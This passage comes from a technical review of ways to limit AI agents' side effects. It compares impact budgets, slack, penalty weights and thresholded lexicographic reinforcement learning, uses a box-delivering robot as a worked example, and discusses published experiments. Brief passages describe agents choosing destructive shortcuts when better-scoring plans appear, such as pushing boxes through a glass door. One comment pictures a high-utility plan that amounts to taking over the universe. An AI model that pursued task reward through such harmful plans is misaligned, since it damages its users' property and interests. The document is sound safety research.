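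Tolerance also varied in the survey. About 77% of respondents would tolerate a household robot's side effects, such as water sprayed on a wall while it cleaned the floor. For a self-driving car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. A manufacturer that set one budget for everybody would therefore displease many of its customers.

### Budgets for language-model agents

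Developers of language-model agents already use budgets, often to limit computing costs. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters to work within limits on tokens (the units of text a model produces), calls to other software, or steps. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out requests by writing code. The design is relevant to impact budgets because it solves some of the same problems, although none of its limits applies to side effects.

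At every turn, the agent receives a message with its total and remaining budget. This is the same idea as adding the remaining budget to the state, expressed in words. Even with this message, untrained models struggled to complete tasks within the limit. Training with a penalty for overspending helped them succeed within the budget more often and overspend less often. The improvement carried over to budgets that the agents hadn't seen in training.

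The researchers compared eleven training objectives, which treat the limit in different ways:

| Reward rule | Below the limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for overspending | Full reward for success | 0, even for success |
| Negative reward for overspending | Full reward for success | −1, even for success |
| Linear cost | Reward falls with every unit spent | Reward keeps falling |
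| Learned price | Full reward for success | A penalty that grows with how often the agent overspends |

With a reward of zero for overspending, an agent that cannot finish within the limit loses nothing by exceeding it. The negative reward makes failing within the limit better than succeeding beyond it, and it generally produced the best compliance. A penalty that rose smoothly with overspending most often gave the highest success rate within a given budget.

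If a cap on side effects is meant to be firm, the negative reward gives the right order of preferences. The learned price doesn't, because its penalty is at most 1, so a successful run that breaks the limit never scores worse than a failed run that keeps to it. Unlike a pure cap, the linear cost gives the agent a reason to stay well below the limit.

Lamb and colleagues also warn that if training limits only the average amount by which an agent exceeds its different budgets, the agent can break tight budgets and compensate by staying well under loose ones. They avoid this by learning a separate penalty weight for each budget. An impact budget would need a similar safeguard, or an agent could damage one user's files and offset this by working carefully for others.

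Limiting an agent's calls or steps is not the same as limiting its impact. An agent can delete a mailbox with one call, while reading a hundred messages might take a hundred calls and change nothing. A tight limit might also encourage harmful shortcuts, as a limit on steps would for the box robot.

To use the same design for side effects, developers would need to measure each action's impact soon after the agent takes it, which is usually harder than counting tokens. In restricted settings, software could compare the data before and after each action and count the unauthorised changes, using a list of permitted changes like the one in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Training would also have to take place in a copy of the real system, because most of the objectives let the agent exceed its budget and learn from the result.

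## Safety first, up to a threshold: reinforcement learning experiments

When no policy fits within an impact budget, the planner has no plan to return. One way to avoid this is to put safety first in a lexicographic order, but stop counting reductions in damage below a threshold, T. The agent brings damage down to T if it can, then does the task as well as possible. If it can't reach T, it gets as close as it can.

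Let C_min be the lowest impact that any policy can achieve. The rule is then

maximise V(π) among policies with C(π) ≤ max(T, C_min)

When T is achievable, this is the same as an impact budget of T. When it isn't, the limit rises to C_min, so there is still a solution.

Suppose furniture blocks the bare floor and the owner insists on a delivery. Any delivery now does at least 5 units of damage, so a budget of 4 has no solution. With a threshold of T = 4, the robot still delivers and takes the mat, which is the least damaging route left.

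But when the agent cannot get damage down to T, it minimises damage however badly this affects the task. If a third route did 4.9 units of damage and took 1,000 steps, a robot with T = 4 would choose it, whereas one with T = 5 would cross the mat in 14 steps. Setting the threshold slightly too low could therefore make the robot far slower.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to explain how thresholds differ from slack. A threshold might require the traveller to arrive within 30 minutes, while a slack might allow a trip 20% slower than the fastest possible. They also point out that a planner can handle thresholds by solving a series of constrained MDPs, adding one limit at a time until no policy satisfies them all. Thresholds therefore cause little extra trouble when the model is known, but difficulties start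 when an agent has to learn by trial and error.

### The donkey and the two plates

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) introduced thresholds to reinforcement learning in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is Leibniz's donkey, which stands between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal the food from the other, so it guards both and starves. As a compromise, the donkey must first eat enough to stay alive, and food beyond that amount doesn't count. Among the policies that keep it alive, the best loses the fewest plates.

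To learn such a policy, the agent keeps a separate value estimate for each objective. It learns the first as usual, except that it caps its estimates at the threshold. For the second, it considers only the actions that are best on the first.

In a 2004 revision, Gábor and colleagues acknowledged that this method can miss the best solution, because the agent caps its estimates at the threshold at every step, before averaging over what might happen next. Suppose the donkey needs 5 units of food on average, and one plan brings either 10 units or nothing with equal probability. The plan averages 5 units, which is enough, but the agent first caps the 10 at 5, then averages 5 and 0 to get 2.5, and so rejects the plan. Any plan that passes the test, however, does provide enough food.

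### Four tests of low-impact agents

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) applied rules of this kind to side effects. They gave the agent one reward for its task and another for its impact, and compared several ways of choosing its actions against an ordinary single-objective Q-learning agent.

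The impact reward needs no list of harms. The designer gives every state a score, Φ, that falls as the environment moves away from how it was, and the agent receives the change in that score at each step:

impact reward = Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

If Φ is −1 whenever a door stands open and 0 otherwise, opening the door adds a penalty of 1 and closing it cancels that penalty. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). The agent is therefore penalized only once for lasting damage and has a reason to repair what it can. Its total impact so far also depends only on the first state and the current one, so it doesn't have to remember what it did in between. The drawback is that temporary changes carry no net penalty, even if the cat gets out while the door is open.

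Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) later reused the four test environments. In each, the quickest way to do the task risks a side effect. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for finishing. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, also subtracts the penalties in the last column.

| Environment | Risky shortcut | Possible result | Hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | Carry two bottles at once | A bottle falls and breaks | 50 per bottle on the floor |
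| Unbreakable Bottles | Carry two bottles at once | A bottle falls, but the agent can pick it up | 50 per bottle on the floor |
| Sokoban | Push a box into a corner | Nobody can get the box out | 25 per wall the box touches |
| Doors | Leave doors open | The doors stay open | 10 for leaving a door open |

The doors show why the form of the impact reward matters. The agent can walk through the doors and leave them open in 6 moves, walk through and close them behind it in 8, or take a corridor without doors in 10. The designers want the 8-move route. An agent that had to keep every door shut would have to take the corridor, but with a potential-based reward the 8-move route has no net impact, because the agent closes the doors it opened.

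The main rule puts a threshold on impact and then maximises the task reward. Smith and colleagues ran it for 5,000 training episodes in each of four environments, and it reached the best possible performance score in all of them. The environments are tiny puzzles, so the result shows only that the rule can work.

Learning was less smooth. In Breakable Bottles, the agent's task score sometimes stalled around episode 2,000 and recovered only around episode 4,000. An agent sometimes moves at random while it learns, which can put it in a situation where every way of finishing the task seems too risky. It then stops doing anything useful. The problem goes away as the random moves become rarer.

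### What noise does to a threshold

Vamplew and colleagues also reported a problem with noisy value estimates, which affects agents that choose actions by a threshold or another non-linear rule.

In the box example, suppose the bare floor is blocked, the robot is allowed to leave the box where it is, and T is 5. Crossing the mat does 5 units of damage, so the robot should cross it. But if the robot's estimate of the damage drifts up to 5.1, crossing is over the threshold and the robot does nothing. If the estimate drifts back down to 4.9, the robot crosses again. With a weighted penalty of λ = 1, the same error would lower the score for crossing from 1 to 0.9, which is still higher than the 0 for leaving the box.

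A designer can reduce the problem by keeping the threshold away from the amount of damage done by any plan the robot is likely to need, but this requires knowing roughly what those amounts are.

### Smooth curves instead of a threshold

Smith and colleagues replaced the threshold with functions that become steadily steeper as an objective gets worse. The agent applies the function to its estimated value for each objective and adds up the results. Their most successful function is

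f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The function gives each additional unit of gain less weight and each additional unit of loss more weight. The table applies it to the box, with damage as a negative number. In the last column, damage is measured in units 100 times larger, so the rug's damage is 0.1 and the mat's is 0.05.

| Plan | f(task value) | f(−damage) | Total | Total with the larger unit |
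|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rug route | 2.40 | −22,025.47 | −22,023.07 | 2.29 |
| Mat route | 1.95 | −147.41 | −145.47 | 1.89 |
| Bare-floor route | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Leave the box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original units, the function works almost like a ban. To make up for the mat's 5 units of damage, the delivery would need a task value of about 10^64. With the larger unit, the robot crosses the rug. The designer no longer has to choose a threshold or a weight, but the choice of units now determines how much damage the robot will do to complete its task.

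Smith and colleagues tested how much the units matter by multiplying either the task reward or the impact reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. They expected the threshold agent to do worse when the impact reward was rescaled, because its threshold would be in the wrong place, but the results were mixed. Across the 16 tests with rescaled impact rewards, the smooth agent did better than the threshold agent during learning in five and worse in two. When the task reward was rescaled, the smooth agent did at least as well as the threshold agent in three of the four environments. The threshold agent was generally better at Sokoban.

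The smooth agent's clearest advantage was in Breakable Bottles, where it learned both objectives from the start and avoided the long stall. To check that smoothness was the reason, the researchers rounded the agent's estimates more and more coarsely before applying the function. Its performance fell, and with very coarse rounding it did worse than the threshold agent. In Unbreakable Bottles, however, coarser impact estimates helped slightly. The threshold agent had an advantage in these tests because its threshold had already been tuned to the tasks.

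The researchers also tried other curves. One squared the impact and subtracted the result from the task value. It did worse than a plain sum because squaring is suitable only if impact rewards are never positive, and a potential-based reward is positive whenever the agent repairs something. Squaring therefore penalizes closing a door as much as opening one.

### Why thresholds break value learning

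Q-learning and value iteration both rely on the Bellman equation. The equation works for an ordinary reward because what the agent has already earned doesn't affect which plan is best from here. Tercan and Prabhu explain that it doesn't hold with thresholds.

Suppose the box has already done 5 units of damage by scraping a door frame, and T is 5 for the whole delivery. A learner that considers only future damage would still cross the mat, bringing the total to 10. To stay within T, the agent would have to keep track of the damage so far, as it would with a budget for every run.

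According to Tercan and Prabhu, earlier work by Vamplew and others showed that thresholded Q-learning fails when the agent collects reward for the first objective during a run. This is a problem for limiting side effects, since most damage accumulates during a run. Potential-based impact rewards help because the current state already shows how much impact the agent has had. This may be why Smith and colleagues saw no improvement in the four low-impact environments when they gave their agents a running total of past rewards.

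Tercan and Prabhu found a second kind of failure, in a maze where reaching the goal comes first and avoiding bad tiles comes second. The first objective pays a reward only at the goal. What goes wrong depends on discounting:

- With discounting, only the final step onto the goal has the full value. Every earlier action falls short of the threshold, so the agent keeps working on the first objective and ignores the bad tiles.
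- Without discounting, every action has the full value, because the agent could always go to the goal later. All actions pass, so the agent can stay on a clean tile forever.

The robot that waited forever at the fork under a hand-picked local slack had a similar problem. Tercan and Prabhu think earlier researchers missed the problem because their agents' second objective was to finish quickly, which pushed them towards the goal anyway.

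### Adjusting the whole policy

To avoid these failures, Tercan and Prabhu turned to policy gradients. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy and adds up the rewards for the whole run, so damage from early in the run counts. It then changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the total, instead of estimating the value of each action.

The agent works on the most important objective that hasn't reached its threshold. If the direction that improves this objective would harm a more important one that has reached its threshold, the algorithm turns the direction until it is within a fixed angle of the direction that improves the more important objective. An angle of 90 degrees would protect that objective only if the steps were infinitely small, so the designer chooses a smaller angle. If no direction satisfies all the more important objectives, the algorithm stops.

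The proof that this works assumes that every objective is smooth and concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak and no other places to get stuck. Neural networks rarely meet that condition. In the experiments, a training run counted as successful if its policy succeeded in at least 90 of 100 test episodes. Of 10 runs, 7 met this standard when safety came first and speed second, and 4 did when the goal came first and safety second. This is progress over thresholded Q-learning, which couldn't solve either problem, but the method is not yet dependable, since even in the better case it failed in 3 of 10 runs on a small maze.

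### Convergence under a strict order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some lexicographic learners converge. This is consistent with Tercan and Prabhu, because Skalse and colleagues use a strict order without thresholds. Their agent minimises damage and considers the task only when actions are practically tied on damage. The least harmful way to continue doesn't depend on how much damage the agent has already done, so the first objective doesn't cause the problems described above.

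For the version that learns action values, the proof assumes that:

- there are finitely many states and actions
- rewards are bounded
- the agent discounts future rewards, or every policy eventually ends the run
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed
- the tolerance for treating two actions as tied is above zero but smaller than any difference between the true values of two actions

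Skalse and colleagues admit that the last condition is strong, since designers usually can't know those differences in advance. Taken literally, it also excludes exact ties, which are the cases where a second objective matters. The condition makes more sense if it applies only to actions whose values differ.

For any other tolerance τ, the proven guarantee is weaker. In the long run, the loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), the same bound as for local slack. When safety is the first objective, this bound limits how far damage can exceed the minimum. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 allows up to 5 extra units of damage.

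They also developed policy-gradient versions, which improve the second objective more slowly while Lagrange multipliers hold the first near its best level. These converge under the same conditions as the single-objective methods they build on. None of the algorithms guarantees safety during training.

In 2022, the researchers compared three of their learners with three constrained learners that had fixed limits on cost or on the risk of high cost. The results varied by environment:

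| Environment | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | All three lexicographic learners and two of the constrained ones were fairly safe | A lexicographic value learner earned the most among the safe ones |
| Crossing a grid with unsafe squares | The lexicographic value learner was safest | That learner earned nothing; the two lexicographic policy-gradient learners earned the most |
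| Driving through a busy junction | All were about as unsafe as an agent acting at random | A lexicographic and a constrained learner earned the most |

In the grid experiment, putting safety strictly before reward kept the safest learner from ever collecting the reward. The agent is pushed in a random direction on a tenth of its moves, so any trip near an unsafe square carries some risk. A threshold that tolerated a small risk might have allowed the agent to collect the reward.

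Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully, because the lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination when they couldn't learn to avoid collisions. That description is generous, since the owner of a car that can't avoid collisions may well prefer it not to drive at all. An agent following the threshold rule also continues with its task when it misses its safety level, so it should at least report the failure to somebody.

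The case for a lexicographic learner is stronger when nobody knows what level of safety is possible, because a designer who wants the safest policy can't express that goal as a fixed limit.

### Turning an order back into a weight

More recent work applies these ideas to larger problems. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent to drive a simulated car with continuous control of steering and acceleration. They used Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic version of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Safety was the first priority, with a penalty of 2,000 for crashing or leaving the road and small rewards for staying in the correct lane.

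Training adjusts the weight on safety automatically. Over three training runs, this weight settled at about 5.7, compared with 1 for the task. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues then fixed the safety weight at 5.7 in a single reward function and trained an ordinary agent with that function. If this worked, a designer could find a weight with one lexicographic training run and reuse it elsewhere.

| Agent | Episodes without a crash (%) | Episodes that reached the goal (%) |
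|---|---:|---:|
| Lexicographic, original road | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Fixed weight, original road | 100 | 0 |
| Fixed weight, new and harder road | 98 | 98 |

On the original road, the fixed-weight agent drove so slowly that it never arrived. The penalty for driving below 20 km/h was too small to outweigh the safety reward the agent earned by staying in the middle of the right-hand lane. The researchers plan to increase that penalty.

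The weight may not explain the slow agent's behaviour. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, the lexicographic agent earned at least three times as much safety reward per step as the slow one, so it would have scored higher under the fixed weight too. The slow agent seems to have settled for the first safe behaviour it found, as the researchers also suspect. On the harder road, the car trained with the same weight reached its destination but ignored the rule about keeping to the right-hand lane. The work is at an early stage, and the simulation had no random events.

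### Learning safety from recorded data

An agent that learns by trial and error causes some of the harm it is supposed to avoid. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this problem by training the agent on existing data. The agent first learns to minimise safety costs, then to maximise reward, with a penalty that grows automatically when the safety cost exceeds a set limit. It also has to stay close to the behaviour in the data, since it can't test anything new. A second version ranks several kinds of harm, so that a car could put avoiding collisions before obeying traffic rules.

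In simulated driving and robot tasks, the method produced fewer safety violations and better task performance than constrained methods trained on the same kind of data.

Yang and colleagues also calculate how much data the method needs. Halving the permitted error takes four times as much data, and doubling how far ahead the agent looks takes 16 times as much. The calculation assumes that the data cover everything the learned policy might do. This assumption is hard to meet for rare side effects, because a robot can't learn about rugs from recordings made in rooms without them.

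The safety bound also applies only to the policy from the first stage, before the agent starts to pursue reward. The proof doesn't cover the second stage, which produces the policy that people would use. The researchers assume that the agent stays safe in this stage because it starts from a safe policy and is still penalized for high costs, and they expect this to hold in practice.

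## When the three rules choose the same plan and when they do not

The robot chooses the mat route with a slack of 4 or an impact budget of 5, but not with any penalty weight. The table shows its choice at every setting if it must pick a single plan.

| Plan chosen | Slack | Impact budget | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug route | δ < 4 | B ≥ 10 | λ < 0.6 |
| Mat route | 4 ≤ δ < 6 | 5 ≤ B < 10 | none |
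| Bare-floor route | δ ≥ 6 | B < 5 | λ > 0.6 |

### Two limits, one set of trade-offs

As an owner raises the slack from zero, the agent's choice moves from the best plan for the task towards less harmful plans. Raising the budget from zero leads to the same plans in the opposite order, from the least harmful towards the best for the task.

In any problem, the slack and budget rules can each select every Pareto-optimal plan. If such a plan has task value v and damage c, and V* is the highest achievable task value, then a slack of V* − v permits only plans worth at least v. None of these does less damage than c, because it would then be better on damage and no worse on the task, so the slack rule can select the plan. By the same reasoning, no plan permitted by a budget of c is worth more than v, so the budget rule can select it too. Both rules select only Pareto-optimal plans if the planner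 breaks ties by choosing the plan that does best on the other objective.

The two settings choose the same route only while the figures stay the same. If crossing the mat turns out to do 6 units of damage, a robot with a budget of 5 takes the bare floor, but one with a slack of 4 still crosses the mat. If a moved chair lengthens the mat route to 15 steps, a robot with a slack of 4 crosses the rug, but one with a budget of 5 still crosses the mat. Choosing between the two rules therefore means choosing whether to limit extra steps or damage when the room changes or the estimates are wrong.

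### From a cap to a weight

The weighted penalty comes closer to matching the other two rules when the robot can randomise and the limits apply to averages. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that, in a finite problem where no state can recur, the expected totals an agent can achieve are exactly the weighted averages of those its deterministic policies achieve. The achievable averages in the box problem therefore fill a triangle on a graph of task value against damage. Its corners are the rug route, the bare-floor route and leaving the box, and the mat route lies inside it.

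The top edge of the triangle runs from the bare floor to the rug. Along this edge, a budget of B allows an expected task value of 4 + 0.6B, up to a budget of 10. Each extra unit of permitted damage adds 0.6 units of expected task value, so the penalty weight that matches the budget is 0.6.

Lagrangian duality makes the connection precise. The Lagrangian adds the unused budget to the task value, multiplied by a weight:

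L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ[B − C(π)]

The score adds a bonus for staying under the budget and subtracts a penalty for exceeding it. Let g(λ) be the highest score any policy can reach at weight λ. The best policy within the budget scores at least its own task value, so g(λ) is at least that value too. Every weight therefore gives an upper bound on the task value the robot can achieve within the budget. The table shows these bounds for the box with B = 5.

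| λ | Best plan at this weight | g(λ) |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.2 | Rug route | 9 |
| 0.4 | Rug route | 8 |
| 0.6 | Rug and bare floor tie | 7 |
| 0.8 | Bare-floor route | 8 |
| 1.0 | Bare-floor route | 9 |

The lowest bound is 7. The best randomised policy, which crosses the rug half the time and uses the bare floor otherwise, also has a task value of 7, so there is no gap between the two. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that there is no gap in constrained reinforcement learning generally, provided some policy meets every limit with room to spare. A budget of zero fails that condition, but a finite problem still has no gap because it is a linear programme.

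### Why the right weight is not enough

The weight alone doesn't determine which route the robot should take. At λ = 0.6, the rug route and the bare-floor route both score 4 after the penalty, and so does every mixture of the two, but only one mixture averages exactly 5 units of damage. The matching weight is also 0.6 for every budget between 0 and 10, so the robot can't work out from the weight which of these budgets the owner chose.

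Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls simply plugging in the best multiplier seriously flawed. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic best policy, so a standard planner with a weight of 0.6 may choose the rug every time, which exceeds the budget, or the bare floor every time, which leaves budget unused.

Szepesvári compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with equal probability, Alice wins the same amount on average whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. He can exploit any strategy of hers except the even mixture. In the box example, suppose an opponent can change λ to lower the robot's score. If the robot always crosses the rug, it scores 10 − 5λ, so the opponent raises λ. If it always uses the bare floor, it scores 4 + 5λ, so the opponent lowers λ. If it chooses each route with equal probability,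 it scores 7 on average, whatever λ is.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with requirements instead of a damage cap. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in a middle region. It can stay in either outer region but not in the middle one. If it chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each region, which is optimal. This policy maximises a weighted sum of rewards only if all three regions earn the same reward, in which case every other policy does equally well.

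Their remedy is to keep changing the weight while the agent works. For a damage budget, the update after each delivery is

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (damage − B)

where η is a step size. With B = 5, η = 0.1 and a starting weight of zero, the robot's deliveries go like this:

| Delivery | λ before | Route | Damage | λ after |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | Rug | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Rug | 10 | 1.0 |
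| 3 | 1.0 | Bare floor | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Rug | 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | Bare floor | 0 | 0.5 |

From then on the robot alternates, and its average damage approaches 5. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this method meets every requirement in the long run and comes close to the best reward. But the owner can't stop the updates and keep the last policy, because if the weight were frozen at 0.5, the robot would cross the rug forever. Their agent therefore treats the current weight as part of the state and learns what to do at each weight.

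Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that reward functions that stay the same over time cannot capture a broad class of goals that includes constrained MDPs.

### Plans that no weight selects

If the robot has to choose one plan, no value of λ will make it choose the mat route, however ties are broken. The mat route scores 6 − 5λ, which beats the rug's 10 − 10λ only when λ is above 0.8 and the bare floor's 4 only when λ is below 0.4.

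No weight λ selects the mat because it lies below the line between the other two routes on a plot of task value against damage. A coin toss between the rug and the bare floor does the same average damage as the mat, 5, but has an average task value of 7 instead of 6. A weight could select the mat only if that route took fewer than 13 steps. At 12 steps, it would be the best plan for any λ between 0.4 and 0.8.

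For one box and a firm limit of 5 units, the mat is still the right answer, and the penalty can't give it.

The gap is smaller when the agent has many plans to choose from, because some of them are likely to lie close to the line. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the gap disappears for deterministic policies in certain problems with continuous states and actions. Even with the right weight, finding the best policy in these problems can be difficult, for the same reason as before.

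### One allowance, used as a cap or as a penalty

Alex Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, compared the two approaches in a blog post under a pen name. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, uses a single number, R, for how much impact the agent may have. "Constrained" impact means choosing the highest-scoring plan whose impact is at most R. "Scaled" impact means maximising

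task score − impact / R

so R is 1/λ. As R increases, both agents move from harmless plans to more ambitious ones, and both eventually ignore impact.

TurnTrout proves that every plan the scaled agent selects at some R is also selected by the constrained agent at some R, in the same order. If a plan has the best score after the penalty, no other plan with the same or less impact can have a higher task score, because the other plan would then have a better score after the penalty too. The constrained agent therefore selects the first plan when the cap equals that plan's impact. The reverse is false, because the scaled robot never selects the mat route. As the owner gradually raises R, the constrained robot moves from the bare floor to the mat at R = 5 and to the rug at R = 10, while the scaled robot goes straight from the bare floor to the rug at about R = 1.67.

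If no catastrophic plan comes before an acceptable one as the cap rises, none does under the penalty either. This favours the penalty, but it can also skip acceptable plans, such as the mat, which an owner who found the bare floor too slow would have liked to try before the rug.

TurnTrout nevertheless prefers the penalty, partly because it reflects diminishing returns. Suppose mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. With a cap of four hours, the agent delivers newspapers. If an hour is worth $10, the scaled agent mows the lawn for a net gain of $10, because the newspaper route's three extra hours add only $25 in pay and would reduce the net gain to $5.

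The post also shows how to check that catastrophic plans appear much later than acceptable ones. Task scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose acceptable plans score between 0.4 and 0.7 and have an impact of at most 1 unit, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. Under the penalty, an acceptable plan appears by R = 1/(0.7 − 0.4), or about 3.3. A catastrophe cannot appear before R = (10 − 1)/(1 − 0.4) = 15, which is 4.5 times as high. This partly answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about a search that jumps over the safe range, because a designer who knows the range is that wide can choose a smaller step. The designer still needs a safe starting value and trustworthy estimates of the four numbers, and TurnTrout expects those estimates to come from informal reasoning.

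With the same figures, a cap guarantees a margin of a factor of 10 and requires no knowledge of the scores. The cap has the better guarantee, though the penalty's true margin may be wider than 4.5. In a comment below the post, TurnTrout agrees that the condition for caps is "nice and simple".

That comment was a reply to Donald Hobson, who had objected to penalties by imagining a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000. Such a plan probably involves taking over the universe, and an agent with any ordinary penalty weight would choose it. Hobson concluded that a constraint is better than a scaling factor. TurnTrout answered that utility in the post is bounded between 0 and 1, and that the agent is safe if the conditions of the theorem hold. TurnTrout also said there were good theoretical reasons against constraints, but did not give them.

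The reply works if the task's utility has a limit. When no plan can gain more than 1 unit of utility, the agent would accept an impact of 10^50 only if R were at least 10^50. But rescaling an unbounded task doesn't help. If ordinary plans score up to 100 and Hobson's plan scores 10^1000, dividing everything by 10^1000 leaves the ordinary plans within 10^−998 of one another. The difference between the best and worst acceptable plans is then too small for the theorem to guarantee anything. Extra task value has to stop counting at some point, as it does for an agent that wants only a hundred paperclips.

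An owner who switches to measuring time in seconds has to rescale both the slack and the weight, but a budget of 5 units of damage stays the same.

### Priorities that pull a weight in two directions

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib gave a different reason why weights can fail. Wray and colleagues constructed an example with four states, two objectives and two actions, "stay" and "leave". The objective that comes first depends on the state:

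| States | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| s1 and s3 | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
| s2 and s4 | Objective 2 | Objective 1 |

The best lexicographic policy is to stay in every state. If objective 1 instead has weight w and objective 2 has weight 1 − w, the agent leaves s1 when w is below 1/3 and leaves s2 when w is above 1/3. It can stay in both only if w is exactly 1/3 and the planner breaks ties in favor of staying. Staying in both s3 and s4 requires w to be exactly 2/3, so no single weight makes the agent stay in all four states.

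The slack in this example is zero, so the conflict comes entirely from priorities that change between states. If the priority order is the same in every state and there is no slack, a finite problem always has a weight that leads to the same plan as the priority order. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest difference on the first objective between policies that aren't tied. If the second objective has a small enough weight, it can never outweigh that difference and only breaks ties. For the box with the task ranked first, any positive λ below 0.6 is small enough.

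The example is therefore relevant to a robot that prioritizes delivery in open water and coral near a reef. In the basic side-effect problem, where the task always comes first, the mat route is better evidence against weights because it becomes unreachable as soon as the owner allows some slack.

### Removing a route the robot wasn't using

With a slack of 4, the robot takes the mat route. Suppose somebody blocks the rug route, which the robot wasn't going to use. The other routes are unchanged, but the best achievable task value drops from 10 to 6, so the slack now allows any plan worth at least 2. The bare-floor route qualifies, and the robot switches to it.

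A change in the other direction is more worrying. Suppose there is a second box, also worth 20, and the robot finds it can push both straight through a glass door in ten steps. This plan has a task value of 30 and does 100 units of damage.

| Available plans | Best task value | Lowest value allowed by a slack of 4 | Slack of 4 | Budget of 5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Original four | 10 | 6 | Mat | Mat | Bare floor |
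| Without the rug | 6 | 2 | Bare floor | Mat | Bare floor |
| With the glass door | 30 | 26 | Glass door | Mat | Bare floor |

When the glass door is available, the slack rule forces the robot to go through it, because no other plan is worth 26. Randomising between plans barely helps. Under the least harmful mixture within the slack, the robot still goes through the door four times in five and does 82 units of damage on average.

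Under the other two rules, each plan is assessed on its own figures. Removing a plan that the robot wouldn't have chosen never changes its choice, and a new plan can change the choice only if it fits the budget or, under a penalty, has the best score. With a penalty, the robot can still choose the glass door if λ is below about 0.22.

The owner's intent determines whether this dependence is a fault. "At most four steps longer than necessary" is a reasonable instruction, and the number of steps necessary does change when the rug is blocked. But an owner who chose 4 because a 14-step delivery is fast enough doesn't want the limit to tighten because a faster, more destructive plan exists.

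### When an agent finds better plans

The glass door illustrates a general argument against a fixed slack. The rule permits plans worth at least V* − δ. As an agent becomes more capable, it finds better plans and V* rises. The lowest permitted value rises by the same amount, so the rule excludes some plans it used to permit. If the new best plans are harmful, the agent has to use one of them or another plan nearly as good at the task. To keep the mat route available after the robot discovers the glass door, the owner would have to know about the discovery and raise the slack from 4 to 24.

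The argument holds only if better plans are more harmful, which isn't always true. If the robot found a clean path of eight steps, V* would rise to 12 and the damage would fall to zero. But there are reasons to expect better plans to be more harmful when the task description leaves out things the user values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent in a world with limited resources whose objective covers only some of what its user values. The paper derives conditions under which optimising that objective without limit makes the user's overall utility arbitrarily low. The slack rule does include a measure of side effects, but the measure only affects the choice among plans that are already close to the best for the task.

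A maximum score limits the problem, but open-ended tasks don't have one. With only one box to deliver, no plan can be worth more than 20, so a slack of 4 never requires a plan worth more than 16.

The penalty's bound on damage also rises with V*, whereas a budget of 5 stays at 5 however good the agent becomes. At λ = 0.5, the glass door raises the bound from 20 to 60, but the robot still crosses the rug because the door scores −20 after the penalty.

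### Aiming for enough

One answer is to fix the level of task value that counts as enough. Call it K. The rule becomes

minimise C(π) among policies with V(π) ≥ K

With K = 6 and a single plan, the robot takes the mat in all three rows of the table. Finding a better plan can't exclude an old one, because V* no longer appears in the rule. In effect, the slack grows by as much as V* does. The donkey that needs only enough food to stay alive has this kind of goal.

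A fixed level also has weaknesses. If furniture blocks both the rug and the mat, no plan reaches 6, whereas a slack always leaves at least one plan. If it blocks only the mat and the robot can't randomise, only the rug route reaches 6, however much damage it does. The owner can add a budget, but there may then be no plan that meets both limits.

Dima and colleagues develop this idea further with agents that don't maximise anything. The user specifies an aspiration, a set of acceptable values for several expected totals. One of their examples is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent plans as follows:

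1. It finds a few deterministic policies whose mixtures include a point in the acceptable set.
2. In each state, it picks several candidate actions and works out what it would have to aim for after each one.
3. It chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals acceptable.
4. When it sees the next state, it updates its aim for the rest of the run.

If the agent's model is correct and no state can recur, the expected totals are guaranteed to end up in the acceptable set. The agent can usually achieve this in many ways, so it can choose cautious actions.

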